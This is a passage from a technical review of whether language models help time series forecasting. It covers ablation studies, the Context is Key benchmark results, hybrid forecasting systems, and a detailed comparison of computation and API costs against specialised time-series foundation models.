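*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that these experiments were too small and too narrow. Tan and colleagues had trained each model on one dataset at a time, which left it little chance to transfer knowledge between fields. Qiu and colleagues used 62 datasets with more than 8 billion observations. They trained on 55 of the datasets together and kept the other seven to test on unfamiliar data.

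They built two kinds of forecaster around GPT-2. In the frozen kind, a trained layer expresses the series in terms of GPT-2's word representations, and GPT-2 does not change. In the tuned kind, training also changes GPT-2's parameters. For each kind, they compared a version using pretrained GPT-2 with one using a randomly initialised copy and one with no language model.

Ordinary GPT-2 had the lowest error on six of the ten familiar datasets for the frozen kind and seven for the tuned kind. On the seven unfamiliar datasets, it had the lowest error on six for the frozen kind and five for the tuned kind. If the three versions were equally good, each would have the lowest error on about a third of the datasets.

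The gain varied widely. For the frozen kind on unfamiliar data, including GPT-2 cut the MAE by 31% on the NASDAQ share data and by 15% on solar power, but raised it by 7% on another dataset. The median reduction was 5%. On familiar datasets, the median reduction was under 2%, and the version without a language model did better on traffic and electricity.

Comparing a pretrained network with a random one is informative only when the random network is tuned, because a frozen random network cannot learn. The frozen random network did worse than ordinary GPT-2 on all 17 datasets. When the random network was tuned, ordinary GPT-2 still did better on 12 of the 17. Riachi and colleagues found a similar advantage with T5. Their randomly initialised models stopped improving early, while those pretrained on text kept improving.

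GPT-2 helped most on series whose distribution shifts over time, such as share prices. Qiu and colleagues checked this by training a small component to route each piece of a series either through GPT-2 or around it. In the frozen forecaster, 65% of the NASDAQ pieces went through GPT-2, compared with 14% of the electricity pieces. Using Qwen3, a much newer language model, did not consistently improve the results.

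Part of GPT-2's advantage may come from the text it was given. The full forecaster also received a written description of the dataset and summary statistics, and its forecasts were noticeably worse without them. The version without a language model could not use this text, so the comparison does not isolate GPT-2's ability to process numbers.

The two studies can both be right. The evidence from Tan and colleagues suggests leaving the language model out of a forecaster trained on a single ordinary dataset. Text training seems to help when the forecaster has to learn from many kinds of series and then predict an unfamiliar one, though even then the typical gain in the frozen forecaster was small.

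### What this says about unmodified models

Neither study tested forecasting from series written as text. In Time-LLM, the trained layers can do most of the forecasting, which is why removing LLaMA does so little harm. In LLMTime, only the language model can forecast, so removing it would leave a program that just formats numbers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) makes the same distinction, grouping Time-LLM with systems in which a separate component processes the structure of the data before the language model receives it.

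Tan and colleagues' results are therefore not evidence that LLMTime fails, although surveys such as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* often discuss both kinds of system together. Qiu and colleagues' results are not evidence that it works either, because their forecasters learned from billions of numerical observations. At most, their findings and those of Riachi and colleagues make it more plausible that text training teaches a network something useful for numbers, as Gruver and colleagues proposed. For an unmodified model, the closest equivalent to removing the language model is to give the same history to a simple forecaster, as Park and colleagues did with their linear models.

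## Forecasts that depend on accompanying text

A cash machine in England was out of service for maintenance for seven days in every fourteen, starting on 30 November 1996, so its daily withdrawals alternated between a normal week and a week close to zero. A good forecaster using only these numbers will continue that pattern, but anyone who also reads a note to assume that there will be no more maintenance will forecast normal withdrawals throughout.

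This task comes from a benchmark that Williams, Ashok and colleagues introduced in *Context is Key* (2024). Other tasks supply other kinds of information. One states that all future values of a traffic series lie between 7.06 and 11.88. Another describes a three-hour heatwave that raises a city's electricity use to about five times its usual level. A third identifies the series as the output of a solar plant, so a reader can infer that it will fall to zero at night.

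Some tasks require causal reasoning. In one, the mayor of Montreal wants to stop field fires and plans to spray piles of trash with water, because field fires and trash fires tend to occur together. The forecaster should recognise that wetting the trash will not prevent field fires.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 71 tasks, 95% of which use real data from seven fields, including energy, transport and public safety. Williams and colleagues wrote all the texts by hand and, where necessary, changed the future values to match, for example by adding the surge during the heatwave. They tested five versions of each task, 355 cases in total, and drew 25 forecasts per case. Eleven people checked a sample and rated the text as useful 95% of the time. The benchmark therefore measures how well a forecaster uses helpful text, but not how often the text available in practice is helpful.

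The score is a version of CRPS that gives extra weight to the time steps the text is about, called the region of interest. If $I$ is this region and $J$ contains the other future steps, the score is

$$\alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{CRPS}_i+\frac{1}{2|J|}\sum_{i\in J}\mathrm{CRPS}_i+10\,\mathrm{CRPS}(v,0)\right],$$

where $v$ measures how far the forecasts break a stated limit, and $\alpha$ divides the result by the typical range of the true values. Lower is better.

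Suppose that a shop closes for 8 days of a 56-day horizon, and a forecaster that cannot read the closure notice has a CRPS of 20 on the closed days and 4 on the open days. The ordinary average over all days is 6.3, but the score gives the closed and open periods equal weight, which raises the average to 12. If sales typically range over 40 units, dividing by that range gives a score of 0.30. In tasks without a special region like the closed days, all time steps are weighted equally.

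### Scores with and without the text

Williams and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt, running each language model with and without the accompanying text. With the direct prompt, they gave the model the text and the dated history and requested all the future values at once. With LLM Processes, a method from Requeima and colleagues, the model generated one value at a time.

| Forecaster | Prompt | With text | Without text |
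|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, chat | Direct | 0.159 | 0.473 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 0.274 | 0.441 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | Direct | 0.290 | 0.421 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, chat | Direct | 0.463 | 0.305 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | LLM Processes | 0.236 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | LLM Processes | 0.539 | 0.378 |
| Chronos-Large | None | – | 0.326 |
| ARIMA | None | – | 0.475 |

When given the accompanying text, the largest Llama model had less than half the error of Chronos-Large. When both models had only the numbers, the Llama model's error was 45% higher, so its advantage came from the text.

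The Llama 3 70B base model did slightly better than Chronos-Large even without the text, so some language models were competitive on numbers alone. The chat version did worse than the base model both with and without the text, as Gruver and colleagues had found with earlier models.

The benefit of the text also depended on the kind of information it contained. Adding the text improved the largest Llama model's score from 0.392 to 0.075 on tasks with information about the future, such as a planned closure, but only from 0.587 to 0.398 on tasks with causal information. The model seems much better at applying a stated fact than at working out the consequences of a causal relationship.

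### Large failures and misleading text

GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank across the tasks than the largest Llama model, but a much worse average score because of a few very large errors. Williams and colleagues count a forecast as a significant failure if its score exceeds 5, meaning it missed the outcome by about five times the range of the true values. GPT-4o had five such failures in 355 cases, and they contribute at least 0.07 to its unweighted average of 0.252, or more than a quarter.

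One of the five came from a task that described the series with equations and included a number in scientific notation. The averages in the table understate such errors because the benchmark caps each score at 5, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a thousand counts no more than one that just reaches the cap.

Adding text can cause failures or prevent them. The chat version of Llama 3 70B, prompted with LLM Processes, failed 18 times with the text and once without it. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted the same way, failed 107 times with the text, nearly a third of all cases, and 35 times without it. The largest Llama model failed nine times without the text and never with it. Numerical models can also fail badly. Chronos-Large did so once, and the smaller Chronos-Base did so 18 times.

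A small experiment suggests that GPT-4o did not always account for the relevance of information. The model forecast unemployment in a US county using figures for the whole state. Williams and colleagues changed the figures or their label and averaged the scores over five cases.

| State figures in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct state, correct label | 0.058 |
| Correct state, labelled as another state | 0.056 |
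| Another state, correct label | 0.197 |
| None | 0.263 |

The wrong label made no difference. GPT-4o apparently followed whatever related numbers it received. A careful reader would have given less weight to figures that seemed to come from elsewhere, and would have made a worse forecast here. But following any related numbers would be dangerous with a prompt full of loosely related reports.

### Letting the language model choose between forecasts

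One way to use a language model's reading ability while avoiding the absurd numbers it sometimes writes is to have another model generate the forecasts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, using LAFP, a method that requires no training. A time-series foundation model, either Chronos or TimesFM, generates every forecast value, and the language model only ranks and grades them.

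The program divides the horizon into up to eight windows. For the next window, the foundation model generates eight continuations. The language model classifies the text as relevant or irrelevant to that window. If the text is relevant, the language model ranks the continuations by how well they fit it. Otherwise, the program picks one at random. The foundation model then extends the chosen continuation to the end of the horizon, and the language model scores the complete path from 0 to 9.

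The program uses the expected grade, $\sum_k k\,P(k)$, instead of the most likely digit. If the language model gives a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the path gets 7.4. The program repeats the procedure 64 times and increasingly favours choices that led to high grades.

Nguyen and colleagues tested LAFP on Context is Key and on Time-MMD, a collection of time series and written reports from nine fields. On Time-MMD, each method received 24 past values and produced a single forecast path, and the table gives the geometric mean of the squared errors in the nine fields. The methods in the first two rows do not use a language model.

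| Method | Context is Key, Qwen 2.5 7B | Context is Key, Gemma 3 4B | Time-MMD, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos alone | 0.274 | 0.274 | 1.883 |
| TimesFM alone | 0.254 | 0.254 | 0.863 |
| Direct prompt | 0.267 | 0.784 | 1.458 |
| Direct prompt with reasoning | 0.220 | 0.593 | 9.353 |
| LAFP with Chronos | 0.260 | 0.264 | 1.387 |
| LAFP with TimesFM | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.787 |

(Chronos-Large scored 0.326 in the tests by Williams and colleagues and 0.274 here, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.)

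LAFP was far more dependable than direct prompting. On Context is Key, its score hardly changed between the two language models, while the direct prompt's score nearly tripled. But LAFP improved only slightly on the foundation models alone, by about 4% to 6% for Chronos and 1% to 4% for TimesFM. Qwen 2.5 7B did better still when it reasoned before writing the numbers itself.

The gains may be small because the language model can choose only from the eight continuations that the foundation model generates. If electricity demand is about to rise fivefold, all eight may miss the increase, whereas a model that writes its own numbers can multiply by five.

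The gains on Time-MMD look larger, but it is unclear how much of them comes from the text. With Qwen 2.5 7B, LAFP cut the error of Chronos from 1.883 to 0.744, but Chronos alone was scored on one random path per window, whereas LAFP picked a path near the centre of 64. In agriculture, a few extreme paths raised the error of Chronos alone to 35.0, against 0.3 for LAFP. The improvement in agriculture alone would lower the overall average error by about 40%. A fairer baseline would be the median of 64 Chronos paths, taken without using the text.

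Nguyen and colleagues found that LAFP with TimesFM did slightly better on Time-MMD without the ranking step (0.751 against 0.772). On Context is Key, removing that step raised the error with both foundation models. The language model's ranking thus seems to help when the text is specific, but less reliably when the text is a general report.

LAFP's clearest advantage is its resistance to irrelevant text. When Nguyen and colleagues mixed sentences from other tasks into each text, the error rose by about 20% for the direct prompt and 29% for the prompt with reasoning, but by only 2% for LAFP.

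Direct prompting also produced some enormous errors on Time-MMD. One series gives the percentage of patients with flu-like illness, which ranges from 0 to 8. Llama 3.1 8B forecast what looked like patient counts instead, and its squared error reached $3\times10^{14}$ on standardised data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the accompanying reports, which contained no numbers to indicate the scale. But the scale could have been inferred from the 24 past values that were also in the prompt.

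### Systems that combine both kinds of model

Chen, Stoffregen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTSLM TeeMoE*, built a system that can either write numbers as text or adjust forecasts from other models. It adds three sets of trained parameters, called adapters, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. One refines numerical forecasts, one forecasts from history and text, and one answers questions about series. A small trained controller sets the weight of each adapter and selects whether the output is numbers or text.

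For a series without text, the system first combines the forecasts of thirteen outside models. The language model receives a summary of these forecasts and of how much they disagree, and then shifts the combined forecast up or down. If $C_\tau$ is the combined forecast for quantile $\tau$ at a given future step, the final forecast is

$$F_\tau=C_\tau+g\,s\,d,$$

where $d$ is the language model's correction, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and $s$ converts it into the units of the series. The factor $g$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction when the outside models disagree strongly. Every quantile at a given step moves by the same amount, so the width of the forecast stays the same.

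On GIFT-Eval, which has no accompanying text, the system had an average rank of 19.99, the third best on the leaderboard in September 2026. The combined forecast had an average rank of 20.66 before the language model changed it. Ranks do not show how much the error fell, but the outside forecasters account for most of the system's ranking.

When a task includes text, the language model writes the dates and values itself, much as in direct prompting. The table shows the scores Chen and colleagues report on the Context is Key benchmark.

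| System | Reads the text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct prompt | Yes | 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, correcting Chronos forecasts | Yes | 0.110 |
| OpenTSLM TeeMoE | Yes | 0.115 |
| Qwen3.6-27B without adapters | Yes | 0.151 |
| Combined outside forecasters | No | 0.292 |
| Toto 2.0 | No | 0.333 |
| Chronos-2 | No | 0.358 |
| TimesFM-3 | No | 0.491 |

The best system in the table has no specialized forecasting components. Most of the improvement over the numerical models comes from an ordinary language model reading the text. Qwen3.6-27B without adapters had about half the error of the combined forecasters, and adding the adapters cut its error by another 24%.

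Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronicle*, trained a small network of 324 million parameters from scratch on both text and time series, instead of extending an existing language model. Text and time series pass through the same internal layers, but the model takes in numbers as segments of 32 values, not as digits, and outputs 21 quantiles per step. On Time-MMD, Chronicle beat every method in the comparison that had been trained to merge text with a numerical forecast. This shows that a model can take in both text and numbers without writing the numbers as text, although the comparison does not measure how much the text contributed.

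### Why this is not evidence for digits

A good score on Context is Key is weak evidence of skill at extending a series. TimesFM-3 has a much better average rank than Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval (29.2 against 49.7), yet its error on Context is Key is 37% higher. When the text indicates that a pattern is about to break, a model that continues the pattern gets a worse score. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a tiny language model and an unlikely choice for numerical work, had the best average score of all the forecasters that Williams and colleagues tested without the text.

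Many of the tasks also leave little to extrapolate. In the 29 tasks on public safety and economics, the history has only three to six observations, and almost everything useful is in the text. A language model can conveniently report in digits what it concluded from a sentence, such as zero withdrawals for eight days, but finding the trend and seasonal pattern in several hundred noisy values is a different task. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* likewise concludes that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised models.

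Results on text written by hand for a benchmark may not carry over to real-world text. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) introduces TimesX, a benchmark with real-world text from 19 fields, and reports that many methods that do well on older benchmarks may fail on it. Simple ensembles that used the text could still beat strong baselines.

A direct test of writing forecasts as digits would give one language model the same history and text twice, and have it write the values as digits in one run and produce them through a numerical output layer in the other. Chen and colleagues had most of what they needed for a related test on series without text, since their system can do both. But they skipped GIFT-Eval for the adapter that writes numbers as text, because they projected that the run would take more than 1,000 hours on an H100 processor.

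## What the computation costs compared with specialised models

The GIFT-Eval run that Chen and colleagues skipped would have taken about six weeks on one H100 processor. Text-serialised forecasting needs so much computing because a language model runs its network for every token, each time step takes several tokens, and each series needs several continuations, so these counts multiply.

### Counting the operations

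For each token, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this rule and adds a term for attention, which is usually much smaller. With $N$ parameters, $c$ tokens per time step, a history of $T$ steps, a horizon of $H$ steps, $S$ continuations and $M$ series, the total without attention is about

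$$2N\,c\,(T+SH)\,M.$$

The history counts only once because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every continuation. If it reprocesses the prompt each time, $T+SH$ becomes $S(T+H)$. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, $N$ is the number of parameters each token uses.

A forecast with a history of 500 steps, a horizon of 96 steps, four tokens per step and 20 continuations has 500 × 4 = 2,000 input tokens and 96 × 4 × 20 = 7,680 output tokens. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2 × 70 billion × 9,680, or about $1.4\times10^{15}$, operations if it has 70 billion parameters. Processing the prompt again for each continuation would raise this to $6.7\times10^{15}$.

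The output makes up 79% of the tokens. Doubling the horizon or the number of continuations would therefore add 79% to the total, while doubling the history would add only 21%.

Attention adds to this because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on interpreting heart recordings, gives the extra operations for reading $K$ tokens and then writing $m$ more as

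$$4Ld\,K^2+4Ld\left(mK+\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width of the network. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. With $K$ = 2,000 and $m$ = 384 for each of the 20 continuations, attention adds about $5\times10^{13}$ operations, or 4%.

The attention term for reading the prompt grows with the square of the prompt length, so attention's share of the computation rises with longer histories. A history of 5,000 steps would take 20,000 tokens, and attention would then add 38% to the rest of the computation. Attention would equal the rest at about 53,000 tokens, or 13,000 time steps. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has half the coefficient for attention, which roughly doubles that length. Under both formulas, attention is a small part of the computation for most forecasting prompts.

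### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, but it has to generate its output one token at a time because each new token depends on the one before. Writing 384 tokens therefore takes 384 runs of the network. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) describes this dependence as one of two bottlenecks in generating text.

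Jin trains models to mark which pieces of a text do not depend on each other, so that a program can generate those pieces at the same time. This would not speed up generating a joint sample path, because every value depends on the values before it. But the 20 paths are independent, so a program can generate them at the same time.

Running paths side by side saves a great deal of time because the processor spends most of each step fetching the model's parameters from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates the time per token for a model on one processor as

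$$t=\max\left(\frac{wN}{R},\ \frac{2Nk}{A}\right),$$

where $w$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $R$ is the memory speed in bytes per second, $A$ is the number of operations per second, and $k$ is the number of texts being generated together. The first term is the time for fetching the parameters, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. The formula takes the larger of the two because the processor can do both at once.

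An H100 can fetch about 3.35 terabytes per second and do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes, so fetching it takes 21 milliseconds, and this has to be done for every token generated. The arithmetic for adding one token to each of 20 continuations takes only about 3 milliseconds. Generating all 20 together therefore takes about 8 seconds, the same as generating one, whereas generating them one after another would take 160 seconds. Reading the 2,000-token prompt takes only about 0.3 seconds, although it is five times as long as one continuation.

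Erdil assumes a rental price of 2 dollars per hour for an H100. At that price, the 8.3 seconds cost just under half a cent. This is a lower limit, because real systems do not reach the processor's full speed.

Using more processors shortens the wait only up to a point, because the processors must exchange results in every layer. By Erdil's simple formula for this delay, a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would run fastest on about 26 H100s, taking 4.2 milliseconds per token, or 1.6 seconds for the 384 tokens. In 2024, the fastest provider using ordinary graphics processors generated about 150 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B, or 2.6 seconds for one continuation.

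### The stored attention state

To write each new token, the model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token. It stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole prompt and everything written so far at each step, or about 842,000 tokens for one continuation instead of 2,384.

The cache takes up memory instead, and it grows with every token, which is Jin's other bottleneck. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) gives its size as

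$$2\times\text{batch size}\times\text{tokens}\times\text{bytes per number}\times\text{layers}\times\text{width}.$$

The factor of 2 covers keys and values. In Llama 2 70B, groups of eight attention heads share their keys and values, so one continuation and its prompt take about 0.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. They would take 6.3 gigabytes if each head had its own keys and values. Twenty continuations that share one stored prompt take about 3.2 gigabytes.

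Loading the 70-gigabyte model onto an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory leaves 10 gigabytes, enough for three such forecasts at once. By Erdil's formula, the processor could handle about 148 continuations, or seven forecasts, before arithmetic slowed it down. Memory is therefore the limit in this example, and longer histories would reduce the number of forecasts further.

### The same forecast with TimesFM-3

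Google Research released TimesFM-3, a time-series foundation model with 330 million parameters, in August 2026. The model groups 32 consecutive time steps into a patch and treats each patch as one token (Jain and Sen, 2026, *TimesFM-3*), so a history of 500 steps needs 16 patches.

Earlier versions of TimesFM produced the forecast one patch at a time, which made them slower and let errors build up. TimesFM-3 adds empty placeholders for the future after the history and fills them all in a single run of the network. It gives nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it does not need to sample.

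Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model's download page, lists a patch length of 32 steps for the history and 64 for the horizon. The 96 future steps therefore need three placeholders if the 32-step length applies to them, or two if the 64-step length does. The table assumes three.

| | Language model with 70 billion parameters | TimesFM-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 330 million | 212 |
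| Tokens for the history | 2,000 | 16 | 125 |
| Tokens for the forecast | 7,680 | 3 | 2,560 |
| Operations | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.3\times10^{10}$ | about 110,000 |

Model size accounts for a factor of 212, and the number of tokens for the remaining factor of about 500. A text model the size of TimesFM-3 would therefore still need about 500 times as many operations if it wrote out 20 continuations digit by digit.

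Only the language model's joint paths capture the dependence between steps, so the two outputs are not equivalent. But even one path takes $3.3\times10^{14}$ operations, about 27,000 times as many as the TimesFM-3 forecast.

### What a provider charges

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft's global services.

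In the worked case, the input costs 1.6 cents and the output 30.7 cents. GPT-6.2 Astra also writes reasoning tokens before its answer. OpenAI bills these as output, and users cannot turn reasoning off completely. Writing 1,000 reasoning tokens for each of the 20 continuations would add 80 cents.

The table compares these prices with the 2024 price of Llama 3 70B, which Erdil cites as 90 cents per million tokens. All amounts are in US dollars.

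| Model | Prompt charged once | Prompt charged 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 2024 price | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, forecast tokens only | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 reasoning tokens per continuation | 1.12 | 1.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 5,000 reasoning tokens per continuation | 4.32 | 4.63 |

The amounts of reasoning in the table are assumptions, because nobody has reported how many tokens this model uses on a plain series of numbers. They affect the total more than anything else in the table. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than before. The forecast itself may also use fewer tokens than shown, because a tokenizer that groups digits in threes would need fewer than four per step.

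It is unclear whether the reasoning is worth the extra computation. When Park and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe its approach before forecasting, the forecasts got worse at the shortest history length. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so this is only weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Measured times

Operation counts predict waiting time poorly, especially for small models. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) timed several foundation models on a V100, an older Nvidia processor, with 512 past steps and 96 future steps, close to the worked case. TimesFM took 51 milliseconds and Timer took 9.

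The arithmetic for a forecast of this size should take a V100 less than a millisecond, so most of TimesFM's 51 milliseconds must be overhead, such as starting each small calculation. Even so, TimesFM was about 160 times as fast as the 70-billion-parameter model, which would take a calculated 8.3 seconds on a much newer processor. This speed gap is far smaller than the difference in the number of operations, which is a factor of 110,000. The speed gap would widen for large numbers of series, because a small model can process many of them together and spread the overhead across them.

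Park and colleagues measured language models directly. They argue that a zero-shot forecaster is worth using if it meets at least one of two conditions. It should either produce a forecast faster than someone could train and run a specialised model, or be at least as accurate. They therefore defined the average cost over $D$ datasets as

$$C_{\text{specialised}}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\text{training}_i+\text{forecast}_i\big),\qquad C_{\text{language model}}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\text{forecast}_i.$$

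For the specialised neural networks, the measured time included training on the full training and validation data and making one forecast. For the single-shot linear models, it included training on the one input history. For the language models, it included generating five continuations and calculating their median. Park and colleagues sent the five requests to OpenAI's models at the same time, and ran the five continuations of each downloadable model as one batch on an A100 processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The 70-billion-parameter models fitted in that memory only because each parameter was stored in four bits.

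Overall, the language models took longer than the specialised models, even when the specialised models' training time was included. The single-shot linear models were much faster than LLaMA-2 7B, the smallest language model in the test. Park and colleagues plot the times on a logarithmic scale and do not list them in seconds, so the results are more useful for ranking the models than for calculating exact speed ratios.

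This test favours the language models because Park and colleagues counted all of a network's training time towards its first forecast. A company that trains a network once and uses it every day for a year would spread that time over hundreds of forecasts. The language models still did worse, which makes the result more convincing.

The times for GPT-4o and the other OpenAI models are harder to interpret because they include network delays and waiting at OpenAI's end, and the requests ran on unknown hardware. They measure how long a user waits but not how much computing the forecast takes. Park and colleagues did not time any time-series foundation models.

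*In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) directly compares Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and fast language model from Google, with TimesFM. Gemini took longer and was less accurate.

Foundation models are slow compared with the simplest forecasters. In *The Complexity Router* (2026), 95% of forecasts on a CPU finished within 0.13 milliseconds for DLinear and 9 milliseconds for PatchTST. For two foundation models on a GPU, the corresponding times were 283 and 1,764 milliseconds. The exact ratios are unreliable because the hardware differed and the foundation models may have handled one series at a time. PatchTST and DLinear were also more accurate than both foundation models on ETTh1, one of two datasets tested.

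A foundation model can also become slow if it does more computation per forecast. The method in *Think Before You Forecast* does this, and it raised TimesFM's forecasting time from 51 milliseconds to 3.2 seconds.

A language model takes about twice as long to forecast 192 steps as 96. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that its time-series foundation model takes the same time whatever the horizon, because it fills in the whole forecast in one run.

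### Many series at once

LLMTime forecasts each variable separately, so its cost is proportional to the number of variables. The traffic dataset in the Informer benchmark has 862. At the prices above, forecasting all of them once with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about 280 dollars without reasoning and 970 dollars with 1,000 reasoning tokens per continuation. Updating the forecasts every hour would cost 24 times these amounts per day.

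Putting all the variables into one prompt would not solve the problem. At 2,000 tokens each, they would take 1.7 million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra accepts at most 922,000 as input. Even if they fit, the model would still have to write every forecast.

Running a model locally avoids the bill but takes a long time. An A100 can read about 1.56 terabytes per second from memory, so by Erdil's formula LLaMA-2 70B takes at least 22 milliseconds per token when its weights are stored in four bits. Park and colleagues forecast traffic 48 steps ahead, which requires 192 tokens at four tokens per step. Forecasting the 862 variables one after another would take at least an hour.

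TimesFM-3 can process all 862 series together, and some of its layers compare different series at the same point in time. To forecast 96 steps from 500 past steps, it would need roughly $10^{13}$ operations for the whole dataset, less than 1% of what the 70-billion-parameter language model needs for a single series.

These costs have limited both the testing and the use of the method. Because of them, Gruver and colleagues left GPT-3 out of the Informer tests and used only part of Monash, and Park and colleagues scored only the last window of each series in their main test. If each of Monash's more than 400,000 series were as long as the worked case, forecasting each one once would cost about 130,000 dollars with GPT-6.2 Astra, excluding any reasoning, or 3,500 dollars at the 2024 price of Llama 3 70B.

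### Whether skipping training pays for itself

Gruver and colleagues present zero-shot use as a way to save money and effort, because the user needs no large dataset and no expertise or computing power for training. That saving is made only once, but every forecast costs more to compute than it would with a specialised model.

Suppose that setting up a specialised model costs $F$ more than setting up the language model, including staff time. If each forecast then costs $u$ with the language model and $v$ with the specialised model, the language model is cheaper only for fewer than

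$$n^*=\frac{F}{u-v}$$

forecasts. Assume that an analyst needs one extra hour, at 100 dollars, to set up a small model that then costs almost nothing to run. The table uses the prices for a prompt charged once.

| Language model | Cost per forecast (US dollars) | Forecasts before it becomes more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 2024 price | 0.009 | about 11,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, forecast tokens only | 0.32 | about 310 |
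| GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 reasoning tokens per continuation | 1.12 | about 90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 5,000 reasoning tokens per continuation | 4.32 | about 23 |

Each update of a series counts as one forecast. A shop that forecasts 1,000 products daily would pass most of these limits on the first day and the highest one within two weeks. Someone who needs only a dozen forecasts, once, would save money with the language model in every row. If the specialised model took a week of work instead of an hour, all the limits would be about 40 times as high.

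Training a model as small as DLinear-S, one of the single-shot linear models, takes very little computation. For ETTm2, it has about 18,000 weights and at most 1,351 training examples. Training takes about six operations per weight and example, so 100 passes through the data would need $1.5\times10^{10}$ operations. That is about as much as one TimesFM-3 forecast, and it covers all seven variables. Training this model and using it once takes far less computation than a single forecast with a large language model, though zero-shot use can save the analyst's time.

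Preparing a carefully tuned model can take substantial time. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) uses energy data to compare foundation models with two standard methods built from decision trees. For each tree model, the researchers selected useful past values and other inputs, ran 250 tuning trials for each quantile, and then trained the final version, while the foundation models needed none of these steps.

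Yet Chronos-2, without any training on the series, had the lowest median error across all the experiments when it also received inputs such as weather forecasts. The foundation models ran on similar hardware to the tree models and were sometimes faster. These results support zero-shot forecasting, but not using a language model for it.

Like language models, time-series foundation models remove the training step. Zhang and colleagues argue that this could let many prediction tasks move from separate training pipelines into databases, which they propose as future research. When a language model is compared with one of these models, $F$ is only the difference in installation effort, which may be close to zero or negative. The language model could still be cheaper for someone who already uses one and needs only a few forecasts.

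Licences can change this cost comparison. Google Research offers the downloadable version of TimesFM-3 only for non-commercial use, so a company would need different licence terms, a paid service or another foundation model.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Users can make text-serialised forecasting much cheaper than in the worked case. Some savings leave the forecast unchanged, while others may make it worse.

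| Change | Saving in the worked case |
|---|---|
| Read the prompt once instead of 20 times | 80% of operations |
| Accept delayed results from OpenAI | 50% of the price |
| Draw 5 continuations instead of 20 | 60% of operations |
| Use 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion | 89% of operations |
| Write each step in two tokens instead of four | 50% of operations |
| Store parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 | 75% of memory, and up to 75% of the time per token |

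Sharing the prompt does not affect accuracy, because the model does the same calculation and stores the result. With GPT-6.2 Astra, storing a prompt for 30 minutes costs 10 dollars per million tokens, and each later use costs 40 cents per million. Twenty separate requests would then cost 34 cents instead of 63, again without reasoning.

Batching also doesn't reduce accuracy. OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, and offers discounts of 30% to users who can wait up to two hours and 40% to those who can wait up to eight. These discounts suit a shop that prepares its forecasts overnight, but not a grid operator who needs a forecast within a minute.

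Park and colleagues' single-reply version of the LLM Processes prompt forecasts 96 steps with one request instead of 96. This makes it a different method, because a chat model that writes all the values in one reply can base each value on the earlier ones. Park and colleagues did not compare its accuracy with that of the original.

Drawing fewer continuations saves computation but affects the forecast. Someone who needs only a point forecast could reasonably start with five, but drawing so few is a poor choice for anyone who needs to know the risk of an extreme outcome.

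Smaller models were less accurate than larger ones, by an amount that varied between tests. On the eight short series, the mean absolute error of LLaMA-3 8B was 3% higher than that of LLaMA-3 70B. When Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise, the gap grew to 16%. In their test over whole test periods, the error of the chat version of LLaMA-3.1 8B was higher than GPT-4o's by 9% on ETTm2, 10% on exchange rates and 4% on weather. These losses are modest for a model that costs so much less to run, although the linear models were more accurate than both.

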